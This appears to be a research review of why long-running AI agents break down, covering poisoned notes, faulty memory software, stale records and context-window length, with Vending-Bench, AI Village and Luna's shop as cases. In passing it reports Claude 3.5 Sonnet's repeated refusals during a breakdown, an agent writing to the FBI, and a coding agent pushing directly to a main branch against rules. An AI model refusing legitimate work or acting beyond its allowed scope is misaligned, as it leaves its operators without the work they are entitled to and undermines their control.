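A single agent can get stuck on false information in its own notes. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. The harness replaced the record of the model's actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the older summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a list of goals. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. This can take a very long time to undo, and the model may pursue impossible goals.

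For example, in Pokémon Blue the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. This error came from the training data, not from the notes, but the goal list probably helped it persist.

Every 25 turns, the harness had a second instance of Gemini check the player's context for hallucinations. The report lists this critic as one cause of such fixations. That is plausible because the critic had the same training as the player and read the same poisoned context.

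For the second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. The model avoided several of the earlier confusions, although the instruction may have kept it from using correct knowledge. The report describes these cases but doesn't give a rate for context poisoning.

### Where memory software goes wrong

Some agents rely on separate memory software that reads their conversations and stores short statements about them. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of such software at three stages, using long generated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users. The conversations came with about 15,000 facts to store and 3,467 questions to answer.

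- Extraction. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the software stored, and accuracy is roughly the share of its stored statements that were correct. Accuracy was below 62% for every system that the researchers could check.
- Updating. When a fact changed, the software should have changed its entry. Most systems missed more than half of these changes, but they made a wrong change in only about 1% of cases or fewer.
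- Answering. GPT-4o answered the questions using the entries that the software retrieved. Fewer than 70% of the answers were correct with any system, and between 15% and 30% contained false information.

A missed update did not always leave a stale note behind, because in many cases the software had never stored the old fact either.

The result closest to the Village's problem is for a measure called false memory resistance. The assistant in these conversations sometimes mentioned false details that the user never confirmed, and the measure is the share of these details that a system ignored. In the shorter set of conversations, the systems stored between 19% and 55% of the false details. The system that stored the fewest also stored only 15% of the true facts it should have kept, so it was probably storing less overall rather than distinguishing the assistant's inventions from the user's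 statements.

GPT-4o also did the scoring, and several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind the system with the highest recall.

### Notes about the wrong task

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied a GPT-3.5 agent in a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent used Reflexion, a method in which a model writes a short explanation of each failed attempt, called a reflection, and reads it before trying again. They define memory confabulation as a false account of the task that the agent stores and keeps acting on, even though each new attempt starts with the correct instructions. They counted a reflection as confabulated if it didn't mention the object the task was about.

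They also introduced the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), which measures how often the agent writes almost the same reflection again:

RRR = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (number of reflections − 1)

On 16 of the 50 tasks that the agent failed at least once, at least half of its reflections after the first were near copies of an earlier one, with a text similarity of 0.85 or more. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

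The rate measures repetition, which a hard task would increase even if the notes were accurate. The researchers therefore ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts with notes now took one each, so the notes had probably hurt the agent's performance on those two. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, even without the notes.

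The paper is inconsistent about the original runs. Its text reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks, but its results table lists none of them as solved. If the text is right, the agent solved ten of those 14 tasks in fewer than ten attempts with its notes and none without them. That would be strange if the notes were about a different task. A mismatch between the old logs and the task labels could explain both this and the score of zero out of 121, so someone should check that score independently.

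The problem may also be specific to an old model. When the researchers switched to GPT-4o mini, the agent named the right object in all 142 reflections, but it still repeated itself at an average rate of 0.53.

### How rewriting changes a note

Even a correct note can become false when software keeps rewriting it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite changes this to liking spicy food and the next to loving very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They call this semantic drift and define it as:

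δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the current memory and K is the truth, though a log of the original messages would have to stand in for K. E converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures the similarity of two such lists, up to a maximum of 1.

Lam and colleagues then suppose that each rewrite adds at most a small error ε. After T rewrites, the drift could be as large as T × ε. If the software corrects the memory against the original log after every N rewrites, the drift stays below about N × ε however long the agent runs. With ε = 0.01, 60 rewrites could add up to a drift of 0.6, while a correction after every ten would keep it to about 0.1. This assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part. They propose a framework based on this idea, called SSGM, but do not test it.

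The measure could also miss the errors that matter most to a shop. For example, it might barely register the difference between "the delivery is expected on Tuesday" and "the delivery arrived on Tuesday." It also doesn't distinguish errors from legitimate updates. *TrajWiki* (2026) made a similar comparison between the first and latest versions of stored memories and found that most remained moderately to highly similar. Memories with longer histories were less similar, but they also covered more events.

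*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that as software repeatedly rewrote a set of memories, it increasingly changed the recorded time of an event and whether the event was described as planned, uncertain or already past. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so the rewriting may not account for all of the increase.

In the same paper, replacing a single correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the correct memory raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it, so deleting every doubtful note is not a safe remedy either.

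Sometimes a single rewrite is enough to turn a casual remark into a definite fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to admin. Both stored it as definite fact in all ten trials. A control system that stored each message word for word never did so.

### Messages to a later self

Agents in the Village have written about this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." The agents use their Google and GitHub accounts to leave handoff notes, lessons learned, essays and poems for their later selves.

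Agents in the Village rarely go back to their notes, according to Asterisk. They write guides for new agents without telling them where to find the guides, and they rediscover lessons they had already written down. They can now search the Village's history, but searching it has not become part of how they work.

The agent receives the memory file every session, so a careless line in it has more influence than a careful document on GitHub. The list of 93 people was in the memory files.

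Notes can also become outdated. Kwon tested this with conversations in which Alice really had been an admin but had since lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both memory products updated their entry and the agent never gave her unauthorised access. When she had lost the role in a conversation that the software never processed, the old entry stayed, with no indication of its age. The agent then granted unauthorised access on 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other.

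A model can recognise that a note is out of date and still not act on the new information. *STALE* (2026) found this in tests on 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly made an old memory invalid. The models were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old situation still held.

Agents can also fail to act on correct notes. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the latest correct value in 55 episodes, but agents acted on it in only 30 of them. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya also found that their model, when asked about past conversations, sometimes made up an answer even though the right one was in its context.

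### Source labels

In Kwon's experiments, labelling a false note with its source did little to stop models from acting on it. Five models decided on access requests while their memory contained the false claim that Alice was an admin. They granted unauthorised access on 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user ("a user states") lowered the rate substantially for only one model. The wording of the claim itself mattered far more. When the note said Alice was "probably" an admin, the rate was between 0% and 40%.

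The effect of an "unverified" tag varied widely by model, and two models ignored it in this task. Agents told to distrust the memory escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. The scenarios were artificial, and Kwon points out that keeping the original wording doesn't protect against someone who writes a confident lie.

A label might work better if it pointed to evidence. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a proposal to make agents cite specific events for each conclusion they store. o3 could not have cited a message containing the 93 contacts. But the other agents could have cited o3, so the citation would have to lead to the original record, not just to another agent's claim.

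### Append-only records

Lam and colleagues propose keeping a log of original events alongside the working memory, so that software can check rewritten notes against it. The log is append-only, meaning new entries never replace old ones. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a similar design that separates source material from the agent's inferences and attaches a citation to each stored fact.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested an append-only store without that separation. An agent answered questions from earlier records and added its own answers to the same store, which started with 90% of its records false. In all but 3.6% of the 220 runs, the store moved towards one of two extremes, either corrected or filled almost entirely with false records. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it filled with false records in all 20 runs.

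The agents were less likely to copy a false record when they knew the fact from training. When every record they retrieved was false, they copied it 71% of the time for the least familiar third of a set of real-world facts and 41% of the time for the most familiar third. They would probably copy false notes about their own contacts or orders even more often, since training does not cover those. However, the records were retrieved at random, and retrieving them by similarity instead led to a 50-percentage-point change in the share of runs in which the false records prevailed.

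### Expiry dates

Expiry dates could remove notes that were once true. Lam and colleagues borrow a formula that gives each note a weight w:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the note, η sets how fast the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With κ = 1 and η = 30 days, the weight falls to one half after about 21 days without use. Software that required a weight of at least one half would then archive the note.

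This expiry rule counts from a note's last use, so a false note that the agent uses every day never expires, while a workplace rule that it rarely needs, such as an attendance policy, does. Counting from the last time someone confirmed the note would let the false note expire, but an unconfirmed workplace rule would still expire while it was in force. Lam and colleagues did not test their version.

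### Checking before writing

Lam and colleagues also propose a gate that rejects any new note that contradicts a set of protected facts. It would probably have let the contact list through, because nothing the agents knew ruled out a mailing list. If the list had been among the protected facts, the gate would have blocked the correction instead.

Chen, Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested a gate that checked new records for consistency. With every model, the share of false records rose to 99.3%, because most records were false and the gate favoured the majority.

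Checks against something outside the agent's memory did better. Dixit and colleagues had a program extract the failed actions from the log and show them to the agent, along with the task, before the agent wrote its reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But naming the object was easy with the task in the prompt, and the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks.

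Kwon let the access agent look Alice up in a staff directory. All three models tested this way decided every request correctly without escalating any. The directory was always right in this experiment, but a real one might not be. *STALE* also reports a substantial improvement from CUPMEM, a system that, when it stores a new memory, decides whether older ones are still valid.

In the experiments by Chen, Chen and colleagues, adding a fixed number of verified records helped more early in a run than late. This may partly explain why people's corrections had so little effect in the Village. By the time people told the agents that the list did not exist, the agents may already have filled their notes with records of looking for it.

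## Do long or full context windows explain the breakdowns?

The AI Village's agents needed notes because their context windows could not hold weeks of history, so a full window is an obvious possible cause when an agent breaks down. Backlund and Petersson examined this for Vending-Bench. Their data show that a full window can't explain how the typical breakdown starts, but they do not rule out that it contributes to others. The paper's abstract goes further than the data support when it suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

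### When sales stop and when the window is full

For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average simulated day on which the agent stopped selling with the average day on which its history reached 30,000 tokens, the most that the harness passes to the model.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
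| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

They report a correlation of 0.167 between the two columns, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. From this they infer only that growing input can't be the sole explanation for the decline. In the paper's conclusion they go further and write that the breakdowns are not directly related to full context windows, because models generally stagnate well after the windows fill.

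The correlation r can be recomputed from the table:

r = Sxy / √(Sxx × Syy)

Sxx and Syy measure how much each column varies around its average, and Sxy measures how much the two columns vary together. For all nine models, the correlation is r = 1,198 / √(8,500 × 6,071) = 0.17. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it is r = 2,993 / √(7,752 × 1,762) = 0.81. Among the other eight models, those whose windows filled later tended to sell for longer.

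The near-zero result therefore depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro took about twice as long as any other model to fill its window, yet it stopped selling after 25 days. Its figures may also come from fewer than five runs. The correlation of 0.81 without it is more stable, staying between 0.79 and 0.85 when any one of the remaining eight models is dropped. But a poor fit alone doesn't justify excluding Gemini 2.0 Pro. With all nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.56 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

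Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows cause failure. Both columns count simulated days, and an agent that writes many messages a day fills its window early. It also has more chances per day to make a mistake and reaches the 2,000-message limit sooner. The two dates would then be correlated even if the window had no effect. Counting messages instead of days would remove much of this problem.

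The averages also hide differences between runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, and the fifth reached a high net worth, so the average of 15 days probably describes none of them. To find out whether agents broke down after their context windows filled, someone would have to compare the two dates within each run.

Backlund and Petersson also argue from timing. If long input caused the breakdowns, they would expect agents to fail while the context window was still filling, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after it was full. This assumes that long input would cause a breakdown right away. If a full window gave an agent a 2% chance of breaking down each day, the average wait would be 50 days. If agents instead failed because old messages had dropped out of the window, they should fail after it was full, since nothing is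 lost before then. Seven of the nine models fit that pattern.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence for the paper's conclusion that full context windows don't explain the breakdowns, because on average it stopped selling 24 days before its window was full. The typical delivery error is also better evidence, because the whole correspondence about the order was normally still in the agent's window when it made the error.

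### Overflow, long input and misleading content

A context window could cause breakdowns in three ways. The text the agent needs may no longer fit (overflow). The text may fit but be so long that the model uses it less reliably. Or the history, even if short, may contain mistakes that the model then follows. A larger window should reduce overflow but could make the other two problems worse.

When an agent's history exceeds the provider's size limit, its next call fails, so this kind of overflow is easy to recognise and can't explain behaviour such as writing to the FBI. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), agents work out where they are by exploring a place through images, and every step adds an image and text to the history. The size limit ended 93 episodes, 69 of them with Claude models. Vending-Bench's harness avoids such failures by passing only 30,000 tokens to models that accept between 100,000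 and 2 million, so overflow there can only mean that the agent no longer sees older messages. Agents can sometimes fetch the missing information again, as they did in *LOCA-bench* (2026), where truncation led them to repeat earlier tool calls.

Agents could also break down late in a run without any problem in the window. Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless run drops to s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

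H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent handles 98% of deliveries correctly and never recovers from a mistake, half of its runs will go wrong within about 34 deliveries (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98), even if the last delivery is no harder than the first. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is only a baseline, but it shows that late breakdowns don't prove that the agent was getting worse.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared this kind of accumulation with the effect of length. Agents carried out tasks of 2 to 32 steps with their history left unaltered, compressed or padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the unaltered history and 33% with padding, a difference that was not statistically significant. With compression, the odds fell by half. Padding made agents less successful overall, but it did not make their success fall faster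 as tasks grew. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline. This may not hold for a run of 2,000 messages, and the result doesn't show why longer chains of steps fail more often.

### Does a smaller window help?

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. The window filling up can't explain this, since an agent with 60,000 tokens loses the least of its history. The agents with smaller windows did not compensate by taking more notes either, because memory tool use did not differ significantly between window sizes.

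This is a small test of one model. If window size made no difference, the three average scores would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. In the standard configuration, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs increased its net worth, so one lucky run could have changed the ranking.

*FronTalk* (2026) offers some support from another task, in which models build web pages over several rounds of feedback and the history can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 started well but did much worse in later rounds, and limiting its context, even to 10,000 tokens, improved its results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the full length relatively well, so a smaller window would not help every model.

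Shortening an agent's history can also do harm. *DeLoop* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks and found that it got stuck repeating actions in 29% of runs with its full history, 50% to 57% with various summaries, and 65% when the harness cut off old text. Its success rate fell from 31.7% with the full history to 18.0% with truncation. An agent may well repeat an action if it can't see its earlier attempt. The context windows in this test were tiny, with the standard summary starting at about 4,000 tokens, so the losses might be smaller at 10,000 or 30,000.

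Shortening the context window removes old mistakes along with the evidence that they were mistakes. This changes both the length and the content of the history, so these tests can't show which caused the difference.

### Keeping the length fixed and adding errors

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of content by planting errors in their running-total task. At turn 100, the history was about equally long whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong.

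Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors, which is an effect of length. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect called self-conditioning. The largest models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided almost all of the loss from length but not the loss from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, so a model that is better at continuing patterns will also be better at continuing a pattern of errors.

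When the Qwen3 models used reasoning, errors in the history no longer lowered their accuracy. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because they did not see their reasoning from earlier turns and so worked out each turn afresh. When ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step, their accuracy still fell as the history contained more errors.

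When asked to recheck their earlier totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and the models then did much worse. Reasoning Qwen3 models hardly benefited, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns worked well for Gemma 3 12B, but a model in this task needs only the last total and the next number. A shop agent may also need older information, such as a supplier's terms from a month ago.

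Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether real agents fail in the same way. They estimate that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They judged this from descriptions of what went wrong, and an agent can repeat an action for other reasons. Pakhomov and colleagues add that the controlled evidence comes from planted histories with no environment, so it leaves out the problems a real mistake, such as a wrong order, causes outside the context window.

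Models that write code show a similar tendency. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models that were given their own failed program often wrote a nearly identical one, and they generally did better when they started again without it. Reflecting first on why the program had failed made a model less likely to repeat it. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 percentage points lower with reflection than with fresh attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way but wrote 2.5 times as much text with reflection.

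Self-conditioning fits well with the later stages of the Vending-Bench breakdowns, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated refusals. It explains the first mistake about a delivery less well, because an agent that has just started has few earlier errors to copy.

### Keeping the question fixed and adding text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks and, in several experiments, added irrelevant text while keeping the question and the relevant passage the same. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning.

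One test used 306 questions about past chats. Models received either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved the results with both versions but did not close the gap. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates when the user attended a gardening workshop and planted tomatoes, although both were there. If a shop agent overlooked a delivery date that was still in its context window, an observer would probably think the date had dropped out.

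The content of the added text also mattered. One sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong lowered performance, and four lowered it further. The history of a vending business is full of such sentences, since order confirmations differ only in a few names, quantities and dates. More surprisingly, models did better when the sentences in the surrounding text were shuffled. Chroma has no explanation for this or for the effect of length. The company sells software that retrieves relevant text for models, so it benefits if people distrust long inputs.

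In a copying test by Chroma, models had to reproduce texts of up to 10,000 words, all the same except one. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. A long, monotonous text may therefore be enough to produce some of the odd language seen in breakdowns, at least in a small model, even when no delivery has gone missing and nobody has contradicted it. The test can't separate the effect of length from that of monotony, though, and Tanner's experiments with Ada pointed to repetition rather than length.

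### Losses after only two turns

Models can also lose track of a task in conversations much too short to fill a context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. One was a problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would take before the boy was ready, then revealed at most one further detail per turn.

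Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given complete. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell even when the instruction was spread over only two turns.

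Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between the top and the bottom more than doubled. Models could often still solve the task, but they tended to guess missing details early, propose a solution and then build on it even after the user had supplied the real details. Vending agents also received their information in pieces, and they made a similar guess when they treated an expected delivery as an actual one.

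Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1 when the instruction was split across turns. With the split instruction, it scored 65.3 when every turn repeated the user's earlier messages and 76.6 when a final message restated everything. The model's own wrong attempts stayed in the conversation in both cases, which could be why its performance did not fully recover.

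The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3, but the tasks differ. A model keeping a running total can ignore how it reached the last number, while a model in these conversations has to decide which earlier statements came from the user and which were its own guesses. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more guesses.

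Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misunderstand what the user intends, rather than being unreliable in themselves. They report a method that substantially reduces the loss. Which explanation is right matters for choosing a remedy, but in both, the problem lies in how the model interprets the conversation rather than in its length.

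### Gemini past 100,000 tokens

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report says that as the context of its Pokémon player grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, so the window was far from full. *Gemini 2.5* calls the observation anecdotal and gives no count of the repeated actions.

A longer history of play also contains more actions to copy, so the observation alone doesn't show whether length or content was responsible. A comparison with reading tasks suggests that content was. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models on questions about whole novels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same on books of up to a million tokens. It could evidently find information in far more text than it had in the game, but a novel contains none of the model's own moves to copy. Choosing a move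 also differs from answering a question in other ways, so settling the matter would take an experiment that replaces part of the game history with unrelated text of the same length.

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review, describes the same kind of failure in web agents. Success rates of 40% to 50% on short versions of a task could fall below 10% when the task was embedded in a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mainly lost track of their objective and got stuck in loops. Failing to find the information was a lesser problem.

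### What persists in tests from 2026

Larger windows have made overflow rarer, but most models still get worse as the input grows, some far more than others. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long records of an agent's interactions, Grok 4.1 kept its score above 50 at up to 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, and at one million Gemini scored below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30. Open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no success at that length.

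Problems can begin long before a context window is full. *LOCA-bench* varied the amount of text describing an agent's environment. At 8,000 tokens, most models completed more than 70% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. The leading commercial models began to pull ahead of the open ones at around 32,000 tokens and were eventually two to three times as accurate. Longer descriptions can also give an agent more to look up, so some of the decline may come from harder tasks.

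Long input also makes many models more likely to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about people or things that did not appear in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers to 42% of these questions when given 32,000 tokens of documents and 54% when given 128,000. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3% to 12%. Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across the 26 models tested at both lengths, although one model's accuracy did not fall. Long contexts could therefore contribute to confabulation in agents, but Llama's error rate was already high with the shorter input, and a false entry in an agent's notes can mislead it however short its context is.

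These tests were all published by March 2026 and don't cover models released since then. Their results make it hard to rule out length as a cause of the older models' breakdowns in Vending-Bench, where the 30,000-token window was about as long as the inputs at which models began to diverge in *LOCA-bench*. A newer model that handles a million tokens well would probably lose little performance at 30,000. If it still broke down at that length, its operators would do better to examine what its history contained.

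## How much do memory design and the surrounding software matter?

The agents in Vending-Bench could store unlimited notes, yet the most successful model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never read back its daily summaries. This may be partly because its context window took an average of about seven simulated weeks to fill, so a summary would have stayed in view for roughly that long without any search. In its best run, Sonnet cited average daily sales and weekend peaks in an order to a supplier, and it could have taken both from recent summaries. But writing notes did not make an agent successful. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Haiku also relied heavily on the scratchpad, and it sold an average of 23 items per run.

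### Luna's attendance policy

A note matters more once the text around it has left the context window. Luna wrote an attendance policy for its San Francisco shop but lost track of it within months, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was apparently still in Luna's stored records. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policies it had written, then asked whether the employee was still a good fit. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. Human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

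Luna could presumably have run that search at any time, but nothing in its context window indicated that there was a policy to look for. The questions from Andon Labs also suggested that someone was unhappy with the employee. The case therefore shows that the search worked when someone asked for it, but it doesn't show that the policy alone would have led to the dismissal.

Saving another note after each mistake may not help. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a coding agent that pushed a change directly to a project's main branch, apologised and saved a rule against direct pushes. Meiklejohn says the agent should already have had that rule, and he expected it to ignore the new copy too.

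### Five ways to keep a history

A fact helps an agent only if it is saved, retrieved at the right time and then used by the model. The main memory designs differ in how much of this they leave to the model.

| Design | What reaches the model | What it tends to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The most recent text, word for word | Everything older, however important | Vending-Bench |
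| Compaction | A short version of the whole history | Exact values and standing rules | Coding agents |
| Self-edited memory file | Whatever the agent chose to write, in every session | Anything it did not think to write down | AI Village |
| Retrieval from a database | Entries that match a search | Entries that nobody searches for, or that similar ones crowd out | Luna's stored records |
| Structured records kept by ordinary software | Current values in fixed fields | Anything that has no field | A shop's stock list |

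Most working agents combine several of these designs. Structured records rely least on the model. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani describes a simple version called the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt with the task and any saved notes, and calls the agent. The script then runs tests, adds the result to a progress file and updates the list. The agent can't forget to check the list, because the script does that before the agent starts. But a task list has no obvious place for a decision such as ending discounts, so someone would have to add a rule for it.

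### The same model with different memories

Field experiments rarely change the memory without changing something else. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, compared ten memory systems while keeping the model the same. They generated timelines of 50 conversation sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, in six settings such as a company's project decisions and a user's budget and diet. Some facts changed over the sessions, and similar facts about other people or projects accumulated. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, they asked the agent questions, and a program scored the answers against a key. They ran each combination of model and memory on 18 timelines.

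They measured how many facts had disappeared from memory, how much accuracy on the remaining facts fell as similar entries accumulated, and how often the agent gave an old value for something that had changed. The table shows six of the ten systems. Each cell lists the figure for GPT-4o mini first, then the figure for the much newer GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI model unrelated to the shop manager).

| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Outdated answers |
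|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Searches the original text | 0%, 0% | 37%, 37% | 57%, 54% |
| MemoryOS | Searches units that a model wrote | 0%, 0% | 35%, 22% | 87%, 85% |
| SimpleMem | Searches units that a model wrote | 8%, 0% | 29%, 11% | 43%, 9% |
| Summarize | Keeps a summary in the prompt | 88%, 56% | 15%, 21% | 56%, 13% |
| Consolidating | Keeps consolidated notes in the prompt | 88%, 97% | 16%, 17% | 19%, 4% |
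| Self-managed | Keeps the agent's own notes in the prompt | 76%, 9% | 17%, 3% | 50%, 6% |

With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the share of lost facts ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on which memory was used. The consolidating memory lost the most facts and was the best at giving current values. It kept up with changes but dropped facts that, like an attendance policy, never changed.

The model mattered just as much in some designs and hardly at all in others. An agent that wrote its own notes lost 76% of the facts with the older model and 9% with the newer one. With naive RAG, which gives the model the stored passages that best match a query, similar entries reduced the newer model's accuracy as much as the older one's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes problems only in the stages it performs. It can't, for example, use a passage that the search didn't return.

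They also conclude that no memory system is best on every measure. Their results support this, but two systems did clearly better than the rest with Haiku 5.5, the newest Claude model in the test. Self-managed notes lost 1% of the facts, lost 3% of accuracy to similar entries, and gave outdated answers 4% of the time. SimpleMem did almost as well, while the other eight systems each had at least one loss of more than 20%. However, a shop that runs for months would produce far more text than these timelines, and Zhu and colleagues found that a memory with a tight length limit lost information with every model.

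None of the ten systems was a plain sliding window or a conventional database of orders and stock, but the results suggest where such a database would help. Questions about totals, previous values or the number of changes were especially hard, because the agent had to work out the answer from the whole history. In longer tests of 200 sessions, the retrieval-based memories could barely count, and an agent with the full history in its window also got worse as the number of items grew. A manager who needs to notice that someone was late for 17 of 23 shifts faces this kind of question, and an ordinary timesheet program could keep the count.

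### Finding the stage that failed

Zhu and colleagues also tested which part of a memory system was at fault. They asked the same questions under three conditions and compared the accuracy:

- A1: the agent uses its memory as normal.
- A2: a perfect search returns the relevant entries from the agent's own memory.
- A3: the agent receives the relevant passages from the original history.

error in searching = A2 − A1

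error in writing = A3 − A2

error in using the information = 1 − A3

Suppose an agent normally answers 50% of questions correctly, 70% with a perfect search and 95% with the original passages. Searching would then account for 20 points of the loss, writing for 25 and use for 5. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a guide to which stage needs repair, not an exact breakdown of the loss, because the stages can affect each other. Nobody has published such a test on Luna, but asking it to search for its policies was an informal version of the perfect-search condition.

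Tests that use direct questions probably make agents look better than they are. When a user asks what the attendance policy says, the agent knows what to look for, but a manager's work seldom provides such a cue. Zhu and colleagues also gave agents tasks that depended on a stored fact without asking for it, such as writing an email to "my gym". Accuracy fell across the systems and settings they tested. Agents with retrieval-based memories often failed to find the fact, while agents with notes in the prompt more often had the fact there but overlooked it. Most failed replies still looked complete. The agent left a placeholder, omitted the detail or used a similar one, and it asked the user for the detail in only a minority of the wrong replies.

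Zhu and colleagues also tested model swaps, which matter to a shop like Luna's. They replaced the model behind the memory at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the old model. Memories that stored passages or extracted units hardly changed, but memories that a model keeps rewriting could lose a lot. The largest loss was in the consolidating memory when Claude Haiku 4.5 was replaced, apparently by the newer Haiku 5.5. By session 50, this memory had lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the swap. Haiku 5.5 also did worse than its predecessor when it ran this memory from the start, losing 88% of the facts compared with 30%. An operator who upgrades a model mid-run could therefore damage the agent's memory even if the new model is better at most things.

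### Project Vend's second phase

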